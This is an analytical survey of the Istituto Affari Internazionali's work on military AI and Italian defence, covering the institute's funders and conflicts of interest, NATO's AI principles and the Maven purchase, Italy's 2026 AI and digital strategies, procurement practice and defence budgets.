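# The Istituto Affari Internazionali on military AI and the Italian armed forces

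## The institute and its publications on defence technology

The Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI, "Institute of International Affairs") is a private, non-profit research institute in Rome that works on foreign policy, European integration and defence. Its defence researchers write mostly for Italian officials, officers and companies. Some of their work is on military AI, which is software that helps armed forces with tasks such as recognising objects, predicting failures or proposing actions. In 2026 the Italian Ministry of Defence issued a Defence AI Strategy, its plan for adopting such software. That September, IAI published a 26-page study on AI and Italian defence, listed under defence on its *Publications* page.

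Altiero Spinelli, an Italian federalist who had co-written a wartime manifesto for a united Europe, started the institute in 1965 and became its first director. According to IAI, the founding bodies were the Fondazione Olivetti, the cultural association Il Mulino and the study centre Nord e Sud. A presidential decree gave the institute its legal status in 1980. European integration is still among the purposes listed in the first article of IAI's *Statuto* (2024). So when an IAI author recommends that Italy develop weapons with European partners, this is roughly what a reader would have predicted before seeing the argument, though the recommendation may still be right.

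IAI says it has about 35 research staff. At the end of 2024 it had 57 people under contract (including administrators) and 254 individual members, according to its *Relazione non finanziaria 2024*.

Nine of the researchers and four scientific advisers make up the "Defence, security and space" programme under Alessandro Marrone. The programme covers defence policy and regulation, the operations of the armed forces, and the technology and industry behind them, always with Italian policy in view. AI is a small part of this. IAI's *Defence, security and space* page lists 23 topics of recent publications, from artillery to hypersonic missiles, and one of them is "big data and artificial intelligence".

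Marrone joined IAI in 2007. According to IAI's *Alessandro Marrone* page, besides running the programme he sits on the academic advisory board of the NATO Defense College, the alliance's school in Rome for senior officers, and advises a European research group on the arms industry. The page also lists him as a current lecturer at the Italian defence ministry's joint staff college, but he dates that teaching to 2018–2023 in a November 2025 CV posted on the ministry's website.

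### The publication series

IAI numbers its publications by year and issue, so Documenti IAI 26|07 is the seventh issue of 2026 in the Documenti IAI series. The defence programme publishes its long technical studies in this series, including those on naval combat systems (95 pages, January 2023), uncrewed combat aircraft (71 pages, December 2023) and artillery (64 pages, September 2024). The series also includes five-page notes and workshop reports. The twelve issues published between April 2025 and February 2026 run from 5 to 28 pages. The AI study is long compared with these, but only about a third the length of the big equipment studies of 2023.

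The other series have narrower limits. IAI Papers run from 3,500 to 6,000 words and are meant to draw reactions from other experts. IAI Briefs, which are always in English, run from 1,500 to 3,500 words. They come out of projects in which the institute takes part and are aimed at decision-makers and practitioners. IAI Commentaries are pieces of three or four pages on current events, such as the two on American politics after the midterm elections among the November 2026 titles on IAI's *Publications* page. The institute also writes directly for legislators. In February 2026 the Senate published one such study, a 94-page survey of Euro-Atlantic affairs that IAI edited.

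### Who pays and who takes part

The Italian foreign ministry is IAI's oldest funder. From 1982 to 2019, IAI belonged to a group of international-affairs institutes that the ministry supervised and supported under a dedicated law. Parliament then repealed the law, and since then, according to IAI's *La nostra storia*, the institute has competed for ministry grants by proposing particular projects. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) awarded that year's grants by decree, citing a 1990 statute that requires public bodies to set their criteria before awarding subsidies. The change matters when reading the funded studies, because the ministry now chooses among proposed studies, whereas it used to support the institute itself.

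The ministry and two foundations, Compagnia di San Paolo and CSF, fund a current IAI project on European defence cooperation, and IAI's *L'Europa della difesa* page names all three. On the same page, IAI promises "particular attention" to promoting greater European integration in defence, an aim the researchers held before they started. Declarations also appear in IAI's publications. IAI (2026), a brief on the EU's defence industry programme hosted on the foreign ministry's website, includes a note linking it to a project called "New challenges for Italian strategic communication". Without that note, the connection between a paper on arms funding and a project on communication would not be obvious.

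The ministry has also funded work for an institute whose outlook differs from IAI's. It contributed money to *Lo stato dell'Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (2025), a study of military AI and its regulation by Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues. They wrote it for Archivio Disarmo, a disarmament institute, together with a union of scientists for disarmament.

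NATO is both a client and a partner of IAI. Its Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that plans the alliance's future forces, sponsors a series of academic conferences which IAI organises with the University of Bologna. The partnership also produced a 2021 volume on AI and NATO decision-making. An official from the command opened the partners' workshop on space alongside Marrone and a Bologna professor (Fasola and La Rocca 2023). NATO's Public Diplomacy Division funded a more openly promotional project in 2017, which IAI describes as part of an effort to communicate NATO's purpose and role. In 2024 the US embassy paid for a project that included a NATO "spring school", which accepted 30 of 530 applicants.

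IAI works with companies mostly through European consortia. It belongs to one that is developing equipment for soldiers and two that work on space surveillance, all of which include leading firms in those sectors. It has also contributed to a project for a European patrol corvette, a small warship, with some of Europe's main naval shipbuilders. Finmeccanica, the Italian defence group now called Leonardo, supported a series of events on cyber and space on which IAI worked with the London institute Chatham House. IAI's statute allows both companies and individuals to become members.

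The corvette project received money from the European Defence Fund, the EU's budget line for joint military research and development. IAI also took part in the interim evaluation of the fund, in a consortium led by the consultancy PwC. The institute therefore helped assess a scheme that benefits its own projects. Such overlaps occur in small fields because the people who know a programme well have usually worked in it, but this is the clearest conflict of interest in IAI's published list of projects.

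Three of the programme's four scientific advisers are retired generals. Vincenzo Camporini led the Italian defence staff, and Salvatore Farina and Pietro Serino each led the army. The fourth, Stefano Silvestri, is a civilian who served as a defence undersecretary in 1995–96. IAI's *Defence* page lists Serino among its experts as a senior non-resident fellow, along with Enrico Credendino, who headed the navy until 2025.

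People like this can tell a researcher which programmes work, which are late and why, and little of that reaches public documents. IAI has also presented research at closed workshops, where officials can correct a draft without going on record. This access is reason enough to read IAI on how Italian procurement works in practice. But a former service chief may be advising on studies of equipment he asked for, and an institute that needs the next contract has little incentive to conclude that a sponsor's programme should not exist. A more ordinary problem is that Marrone, according to his CV, manages the programme's budget and its relations with funders, directs the Documenti IAI series, and writes some of the studies in it. Michele Nones, his co-author on the AI study, is both IAI's vice-president and its officer for preventing corruption and ensuring transparency, according to IAI's *Relazione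 Annuale del Responsabile della prevenzione della corruzione e della trasparenza*.

None of this is evidence that a sponsor changed a finding. IAI publishes its accounts, a code of conduct and the disclosures that Italian law requires of bodies receiving public money, which makes it easier to check than many think tanks. However, the catalogue entry for the AI study lists authors, date and length but no sponsor. IAI is probably most trustworthy on how Italy organises its defence and what it is buying, and somewhat less so on whether Italy should spend more or join another European programme.

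### Terms

Most military AI does work other than firing weapons, such as predicting from vibration data when a part in a helicopter's gearbox will fail, or drafting routine staff papers. Carli reported in *A laboratory to test applications* that defence minister Guido Crosetto told the Senate the ministry's first pilot projects would cover decision support, command, logistics, maintenance and staff work. In *Intelligenza Artificiale e guerra*, an essay for the Italian policy foundation Astrid and not for IAI, Silvestri (2026) takes a similarly broad view, writing that AI is changing the organisation and doctrine of armed forces as well as their weapons and sensors.

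A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends options to a commander, who makes the decision. For example, if a supply convoy has three possible roads, the software could compare recent attacks, weather and bridge loads and rank the roads by risk. An officer then chooses a road and may decide against the top-ranked one.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a munition that circles over an area until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives on it. A person decides to launch the munition but does not choose which radar it attacks. Such a weapon does not need anything we would now call AI, since a fairly simple seeker can home in on a radar signal. Autonomy and AI are separate properties, though people often conflate them when arguing about either.

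With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. For example, an air-defence battery tracks an aircraft and proposes a launch, but fires only if the operator consents. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it. A warship's close-range defensive gun can work this way because incoming missiles may arrive within seconds. The gun fires at them by itself while an officer watches, ready to override it. Under the definition above, a gun used this way is an autonomous weapon system even though an officer supervises it.

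Human approval can also provide less control than it appears to. Silvestri argues that operators tend to approve what the machine proposes, so their formal decision is in practice mostly a confirmation.

### IAI texts that bear on AI

Two publications have AI as their main subject:

- *Intelligenza artificiale e Difesa italiana: sfide e opportunità* ("Artificial intelligence and Italian defence: challenges and opportunities"), by Andrea Grillo, Alessandro Marrone and Michele Nones. IAI published it in September 2026 as Documenti IAI 26|07. It is the one title here wholly about AI and Italian defence.
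- *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, which Sonia Lucarelli, Alessandro Marrone and Francesco N. Moro edited in 2021 for the partnership of NATO, IAI and Bologna.

The remaining texts deal with operations, aircraft or drones, fields in which AI is one technology among several:

- *Taking Multi-domain Operations from Theory to Practice*, edited by Elio Calcagno, on coordinating action across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. IAI published it in February 2026 as Documenti IAI 26|01 (28 pages).
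- *Above and Beyond*, by Elio Calcagno and Alessandro Marrone, on combat aircraft with no pilot on board, as they are now and as they may develop. IAI published it in December 2023 as Documenti IAI 23|24, and an Italian version in July 2024 as 24|08.
- *La nuova partnership tra Italia, Regno Unito e Giappone…*, by Marrone and Nones, on the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Italy, the United Kingdom and Japan are developing a combat aircraft together. IAI published it in April 2025 as Documenti IAI 25|05 (27 pages).
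- A study of the threat from dual-use drones, those with both civilian and military uses, and of ways to counter them, by Pettinari, de Rosa and Sabatino (2020). It is Documenti IAI 20|04, from March of that year (79 pages).
- *La protezione delle infrastrutture critiche dai droni: governance e tecnologia*, by Paola Tessari, Nicolò Murgia and Marrone, on protecting critical infrastructure from drones. IAI published it in November 2026 as Documenti IAI 26|10 (22 pages).

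A catalogue search for "AI" also returns *AI 4 Italy: An Energy Policy Roadmap*, by Pier Paolo Raimondi (February 2026), which is about energy, not defence.

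## NATO's AI strategy and military decision-making

NATO had no AI strategy in March 2021, when its volume with IAI and the University of Bologna came out. The allies adopted one that October. Its public summary lists four aims: to lead by example in using AI responsibly, to speed up adoption while ensuring the allies' systems can work together, to protect NATO's own AI and ability to innovate, and to guard against hostile uses of AI.

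The allies also committed themselves to six principles of responsible use, which cover every kind of application. Suppose an army wants software that finds military vehicles in drone video. The principles would then mean roughly this:

- Lawfulness: the army must build and use the software in line with national and international law, including the humanitarian law that protects civilians in war.
- Responsibility and accountability: people must use the software with appropriate care, and it has to be clear who answers for the result.
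- Explainability and traceability: reviewers must be able to follow, to an appropriate degree, how the software arrives at its labels and what sources and procedures lie behind them.
- Reliability: developers must define the task explicitly (say, finding tanks in open country by day) and keep testing the software on it for as long as anyone uses it. Good results in a desert would not cover use in a forest.
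- Governability: operators must be able to notice when the software behaves in ways nobody intended, and to switch it off.
- Bias mitigation: developers must try to reduce unintended bias in the software and its data. NATO mentions gender and ethnicity. In a vehicle finder, the likelier trouble is a training set with thousands of tanks and hardly any cranes or farm machinery.

NATO calls for "appropriate" care, understanding and human–machine interaction but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Certification can be national, so two allies could apply the same principle and field quite different systems. Such loose wording was probably necessary for 30 governments to accept the text. NATO's commitment to assess the risks or impact of an AI system before deploying it is easier to check.

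NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The new version kept the six principles, took account of generative AI (software that produces text and images) and AI-made disinformation, and made testing across the alliance a goal.

### What the 2021 contributors expected

*NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro, 2021) collects papers and discussion reports from an online conference held in November 2020. NATO's leadership wanted to move quickly on AI at the time. General André Lanata, then head of Allied Command Transformation, wanted AI to improve decisions at every level of the alliance. In his foreword to *NATO-Mation* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2020), a NATO Defense College study, he called ethical reflection essential but added that it "must not slow us down" in exploring the technology.

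The contributors to the conference volume mostly expected the trouble to come from organisations rather than from software. Edward Hunter Christie, whom IAI's conference programme lists as deputy head of NATO's innovation unit, thought the practical road to AI might prove harder than debates about future robot battles suggested. Christie saw four obstacles:

- Armed forces fix their requirements first and receive the equipment years later. AI developers put an unfinished version in front of users and revise it again and again.
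- Defence ministries need many specialists but hire slowly and have little freedom over pay.
- Allies cannot freely pool the data from which the software learns.
- Civilian companies hold the best technology, and the schemes meant to attract them are small. Britain's defence accelerator paid 226 winning proposals an average of about £163,000 each in 2018–19.

The data problem is partly legal. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to defence, but some member states have extended all or part of it to defence through national law, so some allies may be unable to share data that others can. Christie offered three ways around this. Governments could agree on common goals for sharing and each adjust its own rules. Engineers could find methods that use data without exposing it. Or allies could share a trained model instead of the data. For example, Italy would train a model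 on its own images and France would train it further on French ones, without either country sharing its images.

Christie believed that nobody could work out the training data by comparing the model before and after training. This was too confident as a general assurance about shared models, because by December 2020 researchers had recovered word-for-word passages of training text from a language model by prompting it. Sharing a model still exposes less than sharing the archive, but an intelligence service would be right to hesitate to share one.

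The chapter that deals most directly with command, by Paolo Spagnoletti and Andrea Salvi of LUISS University in Rome, is about mission command. Under this doctrine, superiors set a goal and explain the reason for it, and subordinates decide how to reach it. This is useful because plans go out of date once fighting starts, and the people on the spot can revise them fastest. Digital systems work against mission command because they show headquarters what the platoon sees, which tempts generals to direct the platoon themselves.

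Spagnoletti and Salvi give the example of an American system that tracks friendly units by satellite positioning. It helped troops avoid firing on their own side. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks also used it to push units forward when they looked idle from headquarters, and surveys found that headquarters used it mostly to give direct orders to Marine platoon commanders. Spagnoletti and Salvi were reviewing other people's research and had not yet done their planned interviews, so their warning is plausible but rests on a few cases. They thought designers could avoid the problem by building separate tools for each branch, based on the decisions it has to make.

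The conference working group on data discussed this warning, and according to its report in Lucarelli and colleagues, several members advised NATO to spread the ownership of data through the organisation and to measure whether new procedures worked, looking especially for early failures. George Christou of the University of Warwick drew a compatible lesson from business, that organisations should set the rules for data centrally, leave its ownership with their units, and hire "translators" who can explain a model to the people who have to use it. Two other chapters, by Hanna Smith and Franz-Stefan Gady, are about hostile interference in allied politics and have little to do with military command.

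Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, then a doctoral researcher in Zurich, was more worried about suppliers. Google had declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, an American programme that analyses drone video automatically, after employees objected. Fischer also feared that the alliance would divide into AI "haves" and "have nots". In her chapter, she proposed an AI partnership between NATO and industry, staff exchanges, joint projects among national innovation units, and purchasing rules that make defence work more attractive to companies.

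Andrea Gilli reported on the working group on AI, which Marrone chaired. Its members did not expect AI to take decisions for the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, any time soon. They argued that people are reluctant to give up control, and that machine learning needs a lot of data, while political judgement is hard to reduce to data and parameters. The technical argument is much weaker now that language models work from the same memos and cables that diplomats read, but the reluctance remains. The group also proposed more wargames and experiments, an "AI champion" to help allies begin with small projects, and perhaps a cloud service that NATO would run for its members, as it does with its surveillance aircraft.

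### NATO buys Maven

In 2022 NATO created a review board for data and AI to turn the six principles into a certification standard. It made a larger change in March 2025, when it bought an AI system for its operational headquarters from Palantir, an American data company. Karolina Muti of IAI describes the purchase in a chapter of *Taking Multi-domain Operations from Theory to Practice* (Calcagno 2026). She calls the procurement exceptionally fast, a pace that readers of the 2021 volume would not have expected.

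Maven Smart System NATO shares some features with the American programme that Google left. Google's withdrawal therefore did not keep the technology from NATO for long, although the alliance now depends on another American supplier. Maven brings data from many sources onto one platform and processes them with machine learning and large language models. It is meant to help staff combine intelligence, manage the battlefield, plan operations and decide faster. NATO used it in two exercises in 2025, Steadfast Deterrence and Steadfast Duel.

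An exercise can show that staff are able to use the software without showing how often it is right. Muti gives no error rates and does not describe any assessment against the six principles.

### Multi-domain operations and their data

NATO wants Maven partly to support multi-domain operations. The alliance's definition of these, in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Multi-Domain Operations and Digital Transformation* (2025), includes synchronisation with non-military activities and requires combined effects "at the speed of relevance". For example, a cyber unit might disable a radar minutes before aircraft fly past it, while a civilian agency keeps the nearby port open. Someone has to keep track of all three activities at once, and AI is meant to help with this.

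The study that Calcagno edited draws on public documents and on interviews with unnamed people on four dates between July and October 2025. It was finished in January 2026. Leonardo supported the work, as the first page discloses. The company's influence is easiest to see in the part on Italian industry, which is best read as a guide to what Leonardo is offering. Eight of that part's 13 footnotes cite the company's own web pages, and one of these is the only source near the claim that the Italian navy has won recognition for one of the world's highest levels of air and missile defence.

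The American chapter, by Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, contains the most useful evidence for Europeans. The Pentagon set out to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across all its services, but upgrading several generations of command systems to be compatible proved too difficult. The Pentagon now concentrates on particular kill chains, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Since the richest armed forces in the world had to cut back, there is reason to doubt a European plan to connect everything.

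European versions of the concept differ. British planners emphasise work with civilian ministries, and the French add the electromagnetic spectrum and the information domain. German planners expect full adaptation to take a generation. The Italian defence staff adds physical, virtual and cognitive dimensions to the five domains. Muti says implementation across the 32 allies is embryonic. Muti's diagnosis of the data problem is less technical than Christie's. Good tools for sharing information exist, Muti argues, but allies and their intelligence services may not trust one another enough to use them.

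Italy faces the same difficulty among its own services. In its 2022 concept, the Italian Ministry of Defence wrote that it could not create a real multi-domain capability without integrating them faster. Nicolò Murgia and Calcagno find that the army, navy and air force all treat fast data processing as central and will all need AI, supercomputing and cloud services for it. They consider a common infrastructure for the three necessary but hard to achieve.

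The army's main effort is the Tactical Bubble, a set of measures that protects units and their networks in an area from cyberattack and jamming, and links sensors to weapons. In a recent trial in Qatar, the army tested how well information moved among command systems, including five that the study names. Calcagno and Pietro Serino, who wrote this chapter, accept that some older equipment will never connect fully. They are well informed, but Serino led the army when it issued *Army 4.0*, one of the plans the chapter discusses with approval.

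### From a sensor report to an order

The following case is imaginary, but each step matches a job that the Italian army wants the Tactical Bubble to do or that NATO wants Maven to do. An Italian officer commands a multinational brigade. One of its drones films a long vehicle under trees, 20 kilometres ahead.

1. Software scans the video and labels the vehicle a rocket launcher. This probably saves more time than any other step, because an analyst would otherwise watch hours of empty road.
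2. The software looks for other reports about the same wood. A second ally has intercepted radio traffic there, but its law or its intelligence service keeps the recording out of shared systems, or the file format does not match. The chain stops until a liaison officer telephones for a summary, unless the brigade decides to go on without it.
3. A red launcher symbol appears on the digital map that the brigade's headquarters share.
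4. Decision-support software ranks the guns, helicopters and drones within reach by range, ammunition and time to fire. Staff officers can do this by hand, but more slowly.
5. The commander looks at the map and the ranking, and orders the artillery to fire.

Suppose the vehicle is actually a mobile crane. After the first step, the officers see a symbol instead of the film, and the ranking software compares weapons without checking what the target is. The radio intercept might have exposed the mistake, so missing data can leave it undetected as well as delay the brigade. If the second ally sees the symbol on the shared map and reports a launcher in the wood, its report will look like confirmation, although both reports are based on the same few seconds of video.

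Such mistakes can be common even with good software. Suppose the area contains 10 launchers and 990 other large vehicles, and the drones film them all. The software recognises 95% of the launchers and mislabels 2% of the other vehicles as launchers. It will flag nine or ten real launchers and about 20 other vehicles. About two out of three red symbols on the map will therefore be wrong. With 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, the same software would be wrong about one symbol in fifty. The reliability principle ties testing to a defined use because a test score from a tank battle is a poor guide to how often the software will be wrong in a region full of lorries.

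Traceability would help here if the army took it to mean that each symbol must carry the original image and a list of its sources. The commander could then see that the launcher symbol is based on only one film. Looking at the film takes a minute, much less time than the software has already saved. Governability would not help, because the software appears to the operator to be working normally.

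### Advice on doctrine and command

Calcagno and Marrone end the multi-domain study with eight recommendations. They want allies to build systems that work together and to base reform on what Russia and China can do. Within each country, they want the joint defence staff to lead, because three services that reform separately will produce incompatible results. They also recommend strengthening the joint command that runs Italian operations, training officers of many ranks in the multi-domain approach, involving civilian bodies, and adapting old equipment gradually where money is short.

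The study also advises the armed forces to work out requirements with industry, since the technology changes faster than officers can specify it. This is reasonable and close to Christie's argument for constant contact between developers and users. Leonardo, the study's sponsor, would also benefit from this advice, and the study does not discuss how a ministry should keep a supplier from writing the requirements around its own products.

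The paper recommends giving field commanders a "recognised multi-domain picture" that includes data from other services and domains without overwhelming them. The crane example shows why this is difficult. Simplifying a picture means leaving things out, and doubts about a target are among the first things a designer will leave out. The paper warns of overload and of systems too complex or fragile to use in combat, but it covers false entries in a shared picture in less depth.

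Calcagno and Serino want the army to combine "a decentralisation of command along with a centralisation of control". Junior commanders would use their better picture of the situation to act on their own initiative. Their superiors would compare the results with the plan and step in only when strictly necessary.

Spagnoletti and Salvi wanted much the same in 2021, and their Iraqi example suggests why it is hard to achieve. In that example, Franks was also comparing results with a plan. A general who can see a company standing still will often judge it strictly necessary to intervene, especially if people will later ask why nobody did. Doctrine could list in advance the decisions that stay with the junior commander even when headquarters has the same information, and the umpires of an exercise like Steadfast Duel could count how often headquarters overrode those decisions. Calcagno and Serino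 propose neither measure and rely on a new "command attitude" to limit intervention.

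## AI adoption and procurement in Italy and other European countries

Before the Tactical Bubble, the Italian army tried to connect its units through the Forza NEC (network enabled capabilities) programme. Soldiers, vehicles and headquarters would share one digital network, so that when a scout reported an enemy position, it would appear on a tank commander's screen. Military AI depends on such networks to receive the reports it analyses, although Forza NEC was not itself an AI programme.

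In June 2015 IAI presented a study comparing Forza NEC with similar efforts in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The institute's account of the launch, *Forze Armate e innovazione tecnologica nel programma Forza NEC* (2015), lists limited and uncertain funding, with frequent budget cuts, among the obstacles in Italy. Several speakers said the programme had serious problems, especially early on, but that its experimental phase had met about 65% of its goals, which they considered good for such a difficult programme.

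The panel included the head of the army, the ministry's armaments director and the chief executive of Finmeccanica, whose subsidiary was the main contractor. Most of the people in a position to know the figure therefore also had reasons to favour it. The percentage is also a poor measure of whether the network worked. If the goals were a radio, a vehicle computer and the software that passes messages between them, a programme that failed only on the software would meet 67% of its goals, but no vehicle would receive a message.

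According to IAI, the United States managed its military technology as a whole, while national and service rivalries kept Europeans from doing so. The US was less successful than this suggests. The US Army cancelled Future Combat Systems, its programme for networked brigades, in 2009, and Clark describes in IAI's multi-domain study how the Pentagon's later plan to connect all its services also shrank. The advice to agree on requirements with allies is still sound, since armies that buy incompatible radios will have trouble communicating.

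Guido Crosetto also sat on the 2015 panel, as president of the Italian aerospace and defence industry association. As defence minister, he approved both of the ministry's 2026 strategies on AI and data.

### The Defence AI Strategy

*Exploring the Benefits of a New Force Enabler* (Gilli, Gilli and Zaccagnini, 2022), written for the Defense AI Observatory, a research group at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, described Italy as a latecomer to defence AI. By then the Italian defence ministry and all three services had listed AI among their key technologies, and a funding programme was in preparation. Crosetto approved the Defence AI Strategy on 16 January 2026.

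The strategy has four strands: operations, organisation, training and research, and industry. Decode39's *Italy puts AI at the center of national defense strategy* describes some of the plans for each. In operations, AI is to support planning and speed up attacks on targets. In organisation, it is to help with decisions and routine processes. The training strand includes simulation, and the industrial strand covers partnerships with start-ups and other small companies. The ministry also wants its own computing capacity, including supercomputers and quantum computers, and commits to keeping the technology under human control.

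Four new arrangements are meant to put this into practice:

- The AI Office (UIA) carries out the minister's political direction and oversees the work.
- The Defence AI Laboratory (LIAD) tests AI applications and helps to bring them into service. Crosetto told the Senate on 9 April that it would be a permanent operational platform as well as a place for studies.
- A technology development fund pays for new work.
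- A committee, which Crosetto set up to get the strategy carried out quickly, defines the laboratory project.

The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Defence Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a short announcement, promises immediate action and completion "within a limited timeframe". The firmest date is for the laboratory, which Crosetto expected to be operational at the end of 2026. In April, however, the committee still had to assess and define the project, according to Carli. That left less than nine months to design the laboratory, staff it and connect it to classified data. The government could open an office in that time, but is unlikely to have a working test centre.

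Carli's report mentions the technology fund but does not give its size, which matters more than most of the strategy's wording. The ministry could pay for a few pilot projects with €5 million a year, or build software for all three services with €300 million.

### The Digital Strategy

The ministry followed the AI strategy with a broader plan for data and networks, the *Strategia digitale della Difesa*, dated 27 April 2026. The plan describes a move from the "net-centric" approach behind Forza NEC, in which the main task was to connect equipment, to a "data-centric" approach that puts the data first.

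For example, a network lets a brigade in Bulgaria send its list of spare parts to a depot in Italy. But if the brigade and the depot use different part numbers for the same fuel pump, software that forecasts shortages will count it as two products and may order too many. A data-centric ministry standardises part numbers before it buys the forecasting software.

The Digital Strategy has three pillars, and supplying the brigade with fuel pumps depends on all of them. The first is usable data, meaning consistent records. The second is connectivity, without which the brigade's figures arrive too late. The third is security and cyber operations, because an intruder who can change the stock figures can leave the brigade without pumps. The ministry says a deficit in one pillar makes the whole system vulnerable.

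The ministry published its AI strategy, which covers what the software should do, three months before its Digital Strategy, which covers the data, cloud services and computing power the software needs. This order can make sense, since people often learn which data they need by trying to build something. It would become a problem if each pilot project organised its data differently and the ministry later had to make the data compatible.

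NATO sets much of the timetable. According to the Digital Strategy, the alliance wants a system by 2027 for allies to share AI models and data, including data for training AI. It also wants at least 10% of NATO personnel to have advanced digital skills by 2030. The ministry's plan for its own progress looks less detailed. The main text covers implementation, performance measures and risks in one page. The annexes add about three pages on indicators and two on risks, compared with 13 on data governance.

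### How Italy buys equipment

Suppose the army wants the forecasting software for spare parts. For a large purchase, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The army writes down what it needs. The defence staff compares this with the needs of the other services and decides how urgent it is.
2. The ministry enters the programme in its multi-year planning document, which it sends to parliament every year.
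3. If the purchase belongs to a new weapons programme, the minister sends a draft decree to the relevant parliamentary committees, which have 40 days to give an opinion. Since a 2012 reform they can block a programme by absolute majority if it does not fit the ministry's plans. A stand-alone office tool could probably skip this step, but software inside a new armoured vehicle could not.
4. The ministry's armaments directorate negotiates a contract that fixes the specification, the price and the delivery dates.
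5. The Court of Auditors checks that the contract is lawful before it takes effect.
6. The company delivers, and officials test the product against the specification. If it passes, they accept it and the company gets paid.

This works fairly well for a bridge-laying vehicle, which will do the same job in 20 years. It also lets parliament see what the ministry is buying and makes it hard for a company to change the product after winning the contract.

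AI developers work at a different pace, as Christie noted in the 2021 conference volume. Fioretti (2026), in *Governare l'IA militare partendo dal carrello della spesa*, cites a study by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that contrasts procurement times of decades with AI cycles of weeks. If the six steps take three years and the developer releases a version every six weeks, the product the army specified will be 26 versions out of date when it is delivered.

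Speeding up the six steps would solve only part of the problem. The sixth step is based on the assumption that a product will keep behaving as it did when it passed its test. When the company retrains a forecasting model on this winter's data, the model may become better on average but much worse at predicting demand for one pump. If officials do not test it again, the original certificate is not evidence of how the model in use performs. But the army will keep using the old version if every new one needs a contract amendment.

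One answer is for the contract to specify a test the software must pass instead of a particular product. For example, the army could require software to predict 90% of shortages two weeks ahead on records the company has never seen. It would run the same kind of test on each new version and install only those that passed. European procurement law already allows defence ministries to sign framework agreements, under which they place repeated orders on agreed terms, normally for up to seven years. The law is therefore probably less of an obstacle than the habit of specifying software in the same way as vehicles.

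LIAD could run these tests, which may be the most useful part of the Italian strategy. It would change how companies work if it had the power to stop an update from reaching the troops, but it could easily become another step in the process if it only wrote reports.

The government has also considered alternatives to ordinary purchasing. *La Difesa italiana prepara una legge per cyber e sistemi autonomi* (De Robertis, 2026) describes a draft law, due before the cabinet on 4 August 2026, that would give the joint military leadership new responsibilities in cyberspace. According to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Italy revises its military doctrine for a new era of hybrid threats*, the draft would also let Difesa Servizi, a company owned by the defence ministry, set up firms and buy stakes in defence businesses. The ministry could then invest in a small AI developer without waiting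 for a full equipment programme, but it would become a shareholder in its own supplier, which could make it harder to reject a bad product.

### The money

Italy's reported defence spending rose sharply in 2025. Marrone (2026) explains in *Meloni's Defence Policy* that Italy spent around 1.5% of GDP on defence in 2024, and that in March 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government decided to reach NATO's 2% benchmark by the end of the year. The defence ministry's own budget grew by 7%. The rest of the increase came from counting other spending as defence, including some pensions, deployable Carabinieri (military police), and parts of the national recovery plan for "digital, cyber and space transition".

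Italy's integrated defence budget for 2025, which combines the ministry's spending with defence money held elsewhere in government, was €35.5 billion, but Italy reported a total of €45.3 billion to NATO. Marrone writes that the exact make-up of the difference, almost €10 billion, is still unclear. If the larger figure is 2% of GDP, the smaller is about 1.6%.

The recovery-plan item is the most relevant to AI. When officials reclassify a data centre already under construction as defence, reported defence spending rises but computing capacity does not. Any jump in Italian spending on military digitisation in 2025 may therefore partly reflect reclassification.

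At its 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO agreed on a target of 3.5% of GDP for defence by 2035, plus 1.5% for infrastructure and related purposes. Marrone doubts that the allies would accept another recount towards the 3.5%, so later increases will have to include more new spending. Italy has also applied for €14.9 billion in loans from the EU's SAFE programme, the fifth-largest request, to invest in equipment by 2030. Marrone expects these loans to help bring Italian defence spending to 2.5% of GDP by that year.

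The industrial plans for the loans are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much will go to software. Meloni told parliament that the projects would favour dual-use equipment. That could include a great deal of AI, or very little, because Marrone points out that Italian governments like to give military purchases mild names. For example, the army's new attack helicopter is officially an "exploration and escort" helicopter.

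Most new money in the ministry's 2025–2027 plan seems likely to go to existing programmes. START InSight's *Italy*, an analysis of the plan, finds that it mainly adjusts these programmes and does not redefine priorities. Uncrewed systems are a partial exception. TurDef's *Italy's €3.2B drone plan hints at Baykar partnership*, citing the analyst Tommaso Massa, puts their funding at €3.2 billion, of which €2.4 billion is for new armed drones for the air force. The air force programme receives €672 million in 2025–2027, €740 million in 2028–2030 and just over €1 billion in 2031–2036. Fixing the budget that far ahead gives companies the certainty they want, but it also commits money to software that nobody can specify yet.

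The August 2026 draft law would create a separate fund of €10 million a year for military science and technology research. The armed drones cost about 22 times as much per year in 2025–2027. Italy would have other money for military research, but the fund would be small if it is the main new source for AI.

### France, Germany and the United Kingdom

IAI has compared Italy with these countries on subjects related to AI, including army networks in 2015 and multi-domain doctrine in 2026. Some of its recent work also covers the European arms market, and its publications list includes a November 2026 commentary on Germany and the market's rules. The comparison below is not IAI's. The entries for other countries are based on government announcements and public contracts, and the last column gives NATO's estimates from August 2025.

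| Country | Main AI document | Who is responsible | Money | Systems | Defence spending, 2025 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Defence AI Strategy, January 2026 | AI Office; laboratory due at the end of 2026 | Technology fund, announced in 2026 | Pilot projects, planned as of April 2026 | 2.0 |
| France | Task force report, 2019; ministry strategy, March 2024 | AMIAD, the defence AI agency, since May 2024 | About €300 million a year for AMIAD, announced in 2024 | Mistral AI's language models, under an agreement announced in January 2026 | 2.1 |
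| Germany | Army concept paper, 2019 | Ministry, services and procurement office, as of 2025 | €100 billion special fund for all modernisation, 2022 | AI against enemy radar for Eurofighter aircraft; supplier chosen in 2023 | 2.4 |
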